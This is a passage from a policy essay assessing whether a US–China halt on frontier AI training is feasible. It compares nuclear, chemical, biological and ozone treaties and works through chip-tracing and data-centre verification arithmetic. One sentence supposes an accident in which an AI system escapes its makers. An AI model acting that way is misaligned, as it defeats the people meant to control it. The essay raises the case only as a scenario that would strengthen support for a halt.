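Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring exposed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would gain no more than it could have gained by arming openly without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime. So on their account, a large potential gain from cheating does not by itself rule out a treaty. Whether one is possible depends on whether inspectors can see what they need to without seeing much else.

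Negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed putting a sensor at the exit of a single missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would be embarrassing but not militarily dangerous.

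A data centre inspector would need a similar device that shows what the chips are doing without revealing anyone's secrets. Coe and Vaynman say it also helps to have an outside body that tells each side only whether the other is complying, although each side has to believe that the other hasn't infiltrated it. They add that openness helps, because rivals can already learn a lot about an open society without inspectors. China is not an open society, so the United States would need more from inspections than China would, as it did with the Soviet Union.

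### How well the analogy fits AI

Both technologies depend on things that are hard to make, which makes a halt easier, at least at first. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier AI needs thousands of advanced chips. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because many countries have uranium deposits but very few companies can make the chips. Zaidi and Dafoe, who compared the two technologies, nevertheless judge that the nuclear supply chain is easier to control without disrupting industry. The computation needed for a given level of AI also shrinks from year to year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

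Nuclear history also shows the risk of relying on scarcity to hold back a rival. After World War II, the United States secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union could not quickly use the low-grade ore still available to it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, years earlier than American planners expected. An American official who is confident today that China cannot build good chips could be making a similar mistake.

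A halt is harder to achieve because no event has shown the danger of superintelligence as clearly as Hiroshima showed the danger of the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks from AI as subtle, dependent on theory or "fantastic seeming", though the incidents of 2026 have made them somewhat less so. But a demonstration can also show people how useful a weapon is. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union sped up its bomb project and Britain restarted its own. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had more of the effect that halt advocates hope for. Within a year, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most kinds of nuclear test. By then both countries had enough weapons to make the danger mutual. An accident in which an AI system escaped its makers would probably help efforts to secure a halt, while a country winning a war with AI would probably hurt them.

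The commercial value of AI makes a halt much harder. Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, and very few people could expect to profit from nuclear weapons. Private companies build frontier AI, and they expect enormous profits from it. The failed attempts to limit air forces between the wars are a closer match than any nuclear treaty. American negotiators ruled out limits on military aircraft because they could not separate the military aircraft industry from the civilian one. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have made military aircraft easier to limit by banning civilian ones as well, but that countries will not accept such a deal if the civilian product is worth too much. The draft agreement would require a similar sacrifice, though a more bearable one because people could keep the AI they already have.

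It is less clear what follows from nobody having a superintelligence yet. Most nuclear treaties left both sides with thousands of warheads, so a few hundred hidden ones would not have changed much. Someone who cheated on an AI halt might gain a decisive advantage, which makes a halt harder. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can be sure of hitting back after an attack, whereas nobody can identify a level of AI that would be enough for a country.

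A government finds it easier to give up a weapon it has never had. The Baruch Plan ran into trouble partly over when the United States would hand over its bombs, and with superintelligence there would be nothing to hand over. A ban is also easier to inspect than a cap, because inspectors enforcing a cap have to count every missile, while under a ban a single missile proves cheating. The draft agreement loses some of this advantage because it permits existing AI, and the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. Overall, a halt is probably easier to sign than a nuclear arms agreement but harder to maintain.

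The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative whose organisers want governments and companies to shape AI before current choices become hard to undo. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a modest precedent. It banned orbital nuclear weapons before either superpower had come to depend on them, but neither gave up much, because missiles on the ground could already reach any target.

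Time makes a halt harder. The first SALT agreement took two and a half years to negotiate. The INF Treaty took about seven, including a break. New START took only about one, but its negotiators could borrow from START I. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a cap that negotiators proposed on the first day would be looser by the time they signed. After $t$ years, a training run at the cap would match one that originally needed

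$$3^t$$

times as much computation. That is about 16 times as much after two and a half years, and more than 2,000 times after seven. Negotiators could lower the cap as they went along, but clusters small enough to matter would become harder to find. Companies would also be training larger models while the diplomats talked.

Governments can sometimes suspend an activity before they finish a treaty banning it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated a ban, without agreed inspections, and the pause lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union broke it. A similar pause in large training runs could begin within weeks if the leaders involved wanted it. Intelligence services would have to detect violations, and training runs are much harder to detect than nuclear explosions.

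Zaidi and Dafoe list one difference from 1946 that favours a halt. They judge that today's great powers have more in common and know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, so one side's gain is less often the other's loss. Relations between the United States and China have been difficult since they wrote that in 2021, but the two countries still trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did, which gives each something to lose from a breakdown and something to offer in a bargain.

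### What rivals have agreed to

Governments can limit their most powerful weapons without trusting or liking each other. Richard Nixon signed the first SALT agreement during the Vietnam War, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Rivalry is what makes arms control necessary, and it does not by itself rule out a deal between the United States and China.

The main agreements came when neither side was far behind. The Soviet Union rejected American proposals in 1946, when it had no bomb, and in 1964, when it had many fewer long-range missiles than the United States. It signed an agreement in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. China now declines to join nuclear talks for much the same reason, and it is also behind in AI. This agrees with the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a larger lead makes the follower less willing to pause. If the pattern holds, to get a halt the United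 States would have to wait until China was nearly level, or offer China enough to make up for stopping in second place. Halt advocates would consider waiting dangerous, so they have a strong reason to think about what to offer.

Changes in domestic politics can also make arms control possible. Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, and the Soviet view of inspections changed under him. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues more generally that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can have this effect. The end of Trump's term will bring at least one change of leader, though it may come too late if forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are right.

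Inspection methods matter less until both sides want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about nuclear talks, where both sides would first have to be open to an agreement in principle, and do not seem to be. American and Russian officials have decades of practice counting each other's warheads, but New START still expired with no successor. Better verification tools for AI would remove one reason to refuse a halt, but would not give either government a reason to want one. They still seem worth developing in advance, since the satellites that made SALT possible were already in orbit when the talks began.

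Agreements between the strongest rivals have also not lasted as long as some halt advocates would need. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but it mostly restricts weaker countries. No treaty that capped or cut the two superpowers' own arsenals has lasted much longer than the INF Treaty, which survived 31 years. New START lasted 15. Thirty years would be ample for the safety research Carlsmith has in mind, but it is well short of the eighty Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

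## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and ozone as precedents

Halt advocates also cite three treaties that, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep weapons it denies to everyone else, require the strongest countries to give something up. Scher names the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as agreements that have done part of what he proposes. He warns against concluding that a halt would be a normal treaty that governments already know how to run. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the chemical and biological treaties as "some precedent" for checking compliance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues later adopted, and Miotti says the text borrows principles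 from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gan cites the Montreal Protocol as an agreement whose terms the members could check.

### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and in an amount that suits that purpose. Since inspectors cannot see purposes, the treaty also lists chemicals that companies must declare. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly combines a broad ban on superintelligence with numerical limits that inspectors can apply.

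Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons and the factories that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) observe the destruction of the weapons and routinely visit ordinary chemical plants. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. So two rival powers destroyed their declared chemical weapons under international inspection, and a large civilian industry tolerated inspectors.

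The two countries were not giving up much, though. Only specialised units used chemical weapons, for a narrow range of missions, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Neither government thought having the best nerve gas would win the next war, whereas many officials in Washington think something similar about AI.

A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors to any site in the accused country at short notice. The accused country cannot refuse, although it may cover unrelated equipment to protect secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that accused a rival and found nothing would look foolish and might face an accusation in return. The draft agreement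 would make challenge inspections harder to get, because the United States and China would both have to agree to each one.

The host can also keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That is enough time to stop a training run and delete the files, though it may be too little to remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW, which oversees the convention, later found that the Syrian government had used sarin again in 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate, and OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

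Russia's own case is more troubling for a treaty between great powers. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The poison was Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Russia had never declared and that was not yet on the treaty's lists. Russia denies involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed the poison's identity, but Russia remained a member, and Western countries punished it mainly by expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions.

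In both countries, inspectors dealt well with what the government declared but missed what it hid. A banned training run would be harder to hide than a nerve agent, because it needs a large number of chips, while a poisoner needs only a few grams of the agent. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could survive violations, and halt advocates don't think a halt could.

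### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans another whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that held its official documents. Within a couple of years it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian drug research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,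 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. If Alibek's colleagues shared his belief, the two countries were in a stag hunt in which the lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat and also prevented the United States from proving that it wasn't cheating.

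The supplement's remark about verification is wrong for the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a much better precedent for what can happen without verification. Miotti's 2023 text has some of the same weakness. Under it, members would report their own large groups of chips, take suspicions to the Security Council, and negotiate "in good faith" later over inspections and an agency. Members of the convention also spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of US defensive research.

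### Two scales for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop a theory of those two American objections in *Dual Use Deception*. Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses. The paper argues that arms control depends on how hard these uses are to tell apart and how widely the technology is used.

The first scale, which Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability, depends on whether military and civilian versions look different, come from different production processes and sit in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. The harder they are to tell apart, the more inspectors need to see. The second scale, integration, depends on how many uses the technology has and how much it costs to add another. The more uses it has, the more secrets an inspector might pick up. A technology that does badly on both scales falls into what Vaynman and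 Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a great deal and governments can't show it without risking too many secrets.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970: no agreements. Modern biotechnology: an agreement without checks |

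Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which began in the late 1970s, show how the dead zone works. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans said the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections thorough enough to help would reveal too much about American satellites.

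Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They rated 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they did the scoring themselves and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of those is motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to limit.

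The chemical and biological cases also fit poorly with Vaynman and Volpe's argument. Their main table gives modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same scores, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases where inspections can work. Something else must explain much of the difference between the two treaties. One likely factor is timing, since diplomats finished the chemical treaty after the Soviet Union had begun accepting foreign inspectors. Another is quantity, because an army needs tonnes of nerve gas but can grow germs from a small sample. Vaynman and Volpe also mention that chemical companies pushed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

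They place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that a system is for military use would be hidden in its code. An inspector who could read that code might also learn about many other weapons and products, because developers are building AI into all of them.

This argument is persuasive about a ban on military AI, its original subject. A halt would stop both military and civilian AI, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would instead have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as running an existing model. That is still hard, because both activities use the same chips in the same buildings and an operator can switch between them very quickly. A halt therefore also scores badly on the first scale. It scores somewhat better on the second. AI in general is spreading everywhere, but training a frontier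 model is expensive, and only a few companies do it, in a small number of very large data centres. An inspector there might still see the private data of thousands of customers. Frontier training therefore seems to lie between the dead zone and the box that contains nuclear and chemical technology.

A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, space rockets and military rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, which helped to defeat a proposed freeze in 1964. By the early 1970s the military rockets sat in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites became harder to tell apart as they took on more uses. AI could change in either direction. Inspections would be easier if companies came to train models on one kind of chip and run them on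 another, but they might become impossible if ordinary computers became good enough for training.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit how others use technologies in the dead zone instead of who may have them. The American and Chinese agreements so far, on nuclear command and on reporting accidents, are roughly of this kind. Vaynman and Volpe admit that such rules let a state respond only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable, and it probably is for a cyber attack.

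### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to end it completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The treaty has since eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) credits the treaty with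 helping the climate as well as the ozone layer.

CFC makers fought regulation for years. DuPont, the largest of them, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it was working on substitutes that it could expect to sell at a higher price. A worldwide ban would prevent cheaper CFCs from undercutting them. American officials also calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer.

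Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty. From 1990 they also had a fund, paid for by rich countries, that covered the extra costs of switching for poorer ones. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply. The trade rule and the fund did this together. Suppose a country would lose $L$ if it were cut off from the whole world market, members make up a share $s$ of that market, switching costs $c$, and the fund pays $f$. The country does better by joining if

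$$sL > c - f$$

With $L = 10$ and $c = 4$, a country joins without help once members make up more than 40% of the market. If the fund pays 3, the country joins once members make up more than 10%. Each new member increases $s$ for the countries still outside, which can lead more of them to join. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined.

The draft agreement would also use access to AI chips to attract countries, though this would do little to attract the United States or China. In 1987, by contrast, the leading producer of ozone-depleting chemicals was among those pushing for the Montreal Protocol.

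### Finding the missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam. Countries reported that they had stopped producing it by 2010. The gas still leaks out of old foam and refrigerators, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

They can estimate those emissions without visiting a factory. If $B$ is the amount of gas in the atmosphere and $\tau$ is how long it lasts on average, then emissions $E$ must be

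$$E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

A year's emissions equal the change in the amount of CFC-11 in the air plus the amount that broke down. The air held roughly 5.5 million tonnes, and about 2% of it, or 110,000 tonnes, broke down each year. If the total fell by 55,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 55,000 tonnes to make up the difference. If it fell by only 42,000, they must have released 68,000.

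In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed sharply after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, compared with the previous decade. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11. The difference in concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. CFC-11 was reaching a station in Hawaii along with other pollutants from eastern Asia.

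Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, and reporters from The New York Times found foam makers in China who admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper. A year later a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published a more precise answer. They used measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, on a Japanese one, where the level of CFC-11 rose when the wind blew from certain directions. They ran weather models backwards to work out where the air had been. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The stations were too far away to show where the rest came from.

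The Chinese government had meanwhile inspected foam companies, closed illegal producers and promised better monitoring. In 2021 two groups of scientists reported that by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the increase, and emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year.

This case is probably the best example of outsiders catching a violation in a major power and getting it corrected. They did so without needing permission to enter China, and nobody threatened force. But the violators were foam companies looking for cheaper materials, and the government had little to lose by closing them down. In a secret state project to build better AI, the government itself would be the violator. It also took about five years to notice the cheating and nearly another year to locate it. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but it is far longer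 than the 12-month response window in Gan's main example.

### Looking for a substitute and a signal in AI

The obvious substitutes for frontier AI are existing AI and specialised systems, both of which the draft agreement allows. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* similarly proposes powerful tools in place of general and autonomous systems. These substitutes would be enough for many customers, such as hospitals that want AI to read scans.

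However, it would not replace what investors are paying for. A refrigerator with the new gas keeps food as cold as one with the old gas, so buyers gave up almost nothing. Frontier companies are trying to sell systems that can do most human work, and a ban would take that product away. Military planners would see no substitute either, since second-best AI is inadequate if the enemy might have the best. A halt could still suit some of the leading companies, because no new competitor could overtake them. None has taken DuPont's role by lobbying for an international halt, though Anthropic has come closest by supporting pacing.

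Training an AI model also releases no distinctive gas that inspectors could measure. Outsiders may be able to detect the large amount of electricity a training run uses and the heat it gives off, but any other busy data centre shows the same signs. CFC-11 was an unusually good signal because it comes only from human activity, mixes into air that anyone can sample, and lasts for about fifty years. A model's weights can fit on a few hard drives and emit nothing once training is over. Inspectors would need some other signal, and probably the host's cooperation to read it.

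### What treaties do on average

People who cite the Montreal Protocol seldom mention the treaties that achieved little. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to measure how well treaties work in general. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects, but only 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

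The studies measured very different things, from trade to child labour, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale:

$$Z = \frac{\text{estimated effect}}{\text{standard error}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. A value of $Z$ above about 2 means that chance alone would rarely produce the result. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the combined results showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with a rise in child labour, possibly because repressive governments won praise for signing and then faced no consequences.

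This analysis covers far fewer treaties than the 250,000 that *Lessons for COP30* reports, which is roughly the number that exist. Its sample is also tilted towards treaties that researchers have chosen to study. "No significant effect" is also a weaker finding than "no effect". *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, acknowledges that many treaties may seem ineffective only because good studies of them are lacking. A treaty that every country has joined is especially hard to study, because there is no country outside it to compare with.

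The researchers also left out treaties between only two countries, which is the more important gap for judging a halt. That excludes SALT, the INF Treaty and New START, which resemble a deal between the United States and China more than a convention on children's rights does. The average is a reason to doubt treaties in general, but it is weak evidence about treaties between two countries.

Some details are more encouraging. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to do better, particularly those with fewer than about five, and the draft agreement would start with two. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help, and the draft has extensive enforcement provisions, including military strikes. But countries may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case the apparent benefit would come from that intention. Rules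 on transparency and oversight showed no benefit, which looks bad for a treaty built around inspections. However, oversight in a human rights treaty often means a committee that reads reports, which is different from placing a monitor in a data centre.

The measured effects of treaties were larger soon after signing than at later legal stages. Poirier and Hoffman think the attention and contacts from negotiating may matter more than the law that follows. This would be encouraging for a quick pause but worrying for a halt that has to last decades.

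Treaties can also fail before they take effect. A study of 128 arms control agreements (Uppsala University, 2026) found that 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem by making it a political agreement that did not need US Senate approval, but the next US president withdrew from it three years later.

A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The chemical convention shows that great powers have let foreigners inspect private industry, and the CFC-11 case shows that China has corrected a violation that outsiders discovered. But if only one treaty in five worked, three picked at random would all be successes less than 1% of the time, so a list of three successes mostly reflects how someone chose the cases. A critic who cites only Biopreparat is being selective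 in the same way.

A better method is to start from the average success rate and adjust it. Suppose again that one treaty in five works, which is odds of 1 to 4. If successful treaties are twice as likely as failed ones to have few negotiators, and twice as likely to have real penalties, a treaty with both has odds of 4 to 4, or an even chance, assuming the two features are independent. These numbers are invented, and the same method can also lower the estimate for a halt. If failed treaties are four times as likely as successful ones to ban something their strongest members badly want, the odds for a halt return to 1 to 4.

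## Whether chips and data centres can be verified

Training an AI model releases no gas that outsiders could sample, so proposals for verifying a halt rely mainly on counting chips. Inspectors could probably confirm that a large declared data centre had stopped training, if its owner let them in and accepted a lot of disruption. They would have much more trouble showing that a country had no undeclared cluster of a thousand chips. The draft agreement's limit is far lower than that, at sixteen chips.

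### Why the proposals count chips

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which had not yet gone through formal peer review, argues that counting AI chips would intrude on less of the economy than monitoring the other things a developer needs. Electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and data take up hardly any space, whereas AI chips are specialised and, in the numbers that frontier training requires, bulky.

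Few companies can make AI chips. TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three factories can use the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies also dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. An AI chip has so much of this memory that inspectors could easily tell it from a smartphone chip.

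Counting is only part of the job. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that developers describe their declared work truthfully, that this work obeys the rules, that declared data centres do nothing else on the side, and that there are no hidden ones. A sensible cheat would go for the weakest point, so the chance of catching one is roughly

$$P \approx \min(P_1, P_2, P_3, P_4)$$

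If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating in declared data centres but only 20% of hidden projects, a cheat who knows this can hide the project and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

### The arithmetic behind the sixteen-chip limit

The time a training run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times r \times u}$$

where $C$ is the size of the run in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is each chip's top speed and $u$ is the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% use that is about 4 × 10^14, so a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 chips about 29 days and sixteen chips about five years.

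Scher and colleagues calculate 12 days and two years, assuming 50% use and 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chip work twice as fast. Both sets of figures are correct, but the shorter times are more relevant to the draft because it counts 8-bit operations in full and a cheat would presumably use the fastest method that worked.

Two years is long enough to make the limit reasonable for new models. The limit is less suited to the lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Sixteen chips would reach that ceiling in 73 days on the drafters' assumptions, or in six months on the slower ones, so the draft leaves enough hardware unmonitored for someone to break this rule. The drafters mention eight chips as a possible lower limit, but that would only double the time. They chose sixteen partly because smaller groups are even harder to find.

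The limit is based on speed, so it covers any group of chips that together are faster than sixteen H100s. A single rack-sized Nvidia server, the GB200 NVL72, already exceeds it. Without this rule, each new generation of chips would loosen the limit.

### Tracing chips from factory to data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracing chips over searching for secret data centres, because secret buildings may be hard to detect, whereas every chip starts in one of a few factories. Inspectors would follow new chips from manufacture through packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Under the draft, each member government would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give the Technical Body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips.

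Chips might eventually report their own location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, at speed $c$, so a chip that answers after time $t$ can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

If a chip answers a server's message within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. This could show which region a chip was in without revealing the building, which might suit a government that doesn't want inspectors on site. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

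Tracing works less well for chips that companies have already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Most went to large, well-known data centres, and investigators could find many of the others through sales records, compulsory reporting and payments to owners who came forward. Smuggled chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. Foreign inspectors would be relying on sales records to check China's declarations, but those records would be a poor guide to where the smuggled chips are now.

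The drafters argue that old chips matter even if newer ones will soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. This seems right, since ten thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether the world has 5 million others or 50 million. Old chips do drop out of use after a few years, but a cheat would have good reason to keep them running.

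China's own chip industry is a separate difficulty. Scher and colleagues concede that it already makes some notable AI chips but still consider chip production easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. American and Taiwanese records give at least a partial check on China's purchases of chips made in Taiwan. For chips made in China, other governments would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories, and on Chinese records for everything produced before the inspectors arrived.

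The draft would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, and would let the Executive Council cap the number of chips made each year. That might work technically, but China has been building its chip industry to end its dependence on the United States, and the draft would give an American inspector a say in whether China's factories run.

### Finding undeclared sites

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them draws at least 70 megawatts. That much power requires heavy transmission lines, which are visible on commercial satellite images, and produces a lot of heat. Inspectors could visit every site with an unusually high power draw, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to confirm what was there. But sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, which is too little to detect by satellite.

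The table combines this power arithmetic with Scher and colleagues' judgements and timetable. The shorter training times use their assumptions, and the longer ones assume 16-bit numbers at 40%.

| H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find | On the register by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3–7 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1–3 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
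| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12–29 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4–10 months | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2–5 years | Challenging | Year 2 |

On this timetable, most clusters would be registered shortly before they could finish a banned run. A cluster of a thousand chips would need at least 12 days to finish one, and its registration deadline is day 10. A cluster of a hundred would need about 117 days, and its deadline is day 100. The largest sites could finish sooner, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are.

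However, the drafters' timetable does not match the treaty text. Article V's 120-day deadline applies to every cluster above the limit, but the drafters expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years. A government could miss the deadline while doing everything the drafters expect, and its rival would struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

The timetable also assumes that the government is honestly searching its own territory, with tax records, police and the power to demand answers. If that government wants to hide a project, a foreign agency looking for it has to rely on satellites, spies, spot checks and whatever insiders are willing to tell it.

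### Inspecting declared sites

Anyone who walks into a large data centre can see what it is, so a visit would settle most doubts about a suspect building. At declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no one removed any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

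Occasional visits would not be enough at the largest sites. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. On the draft's assumptions, 100,000 H100s could finish about four training runs of the maximum permitted size in that time. The draft therefore also requires continuous monitoring. American regulators do something similar by stationing two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

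Cameras and seals show where the chips are, but not what they are computing. The surest solution is to switch the chips off, which inspectors can confirm by checking the chips and the power meter. The draft requires this wherever verification fails. A government that wanted a halt badly enough could therefore have a verified one at its declared sites almost immediately, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

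### Telling training from ordinary use

If a halt lets existing AI keep running, inspectors need a way to distinguish running a model from training one. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate freely within a group but restrict the connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Inspectors would still need to be on site to check that nobody altered the cables.

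A group of 128 chips, the example given, could reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in three to seven and a half months if the chips are H100s. The connection limit would prevent a frontier training run but would not by itself enforce the draft's much lower ceiling. Smaller groups would help but might not run the largest existing models efficiently.

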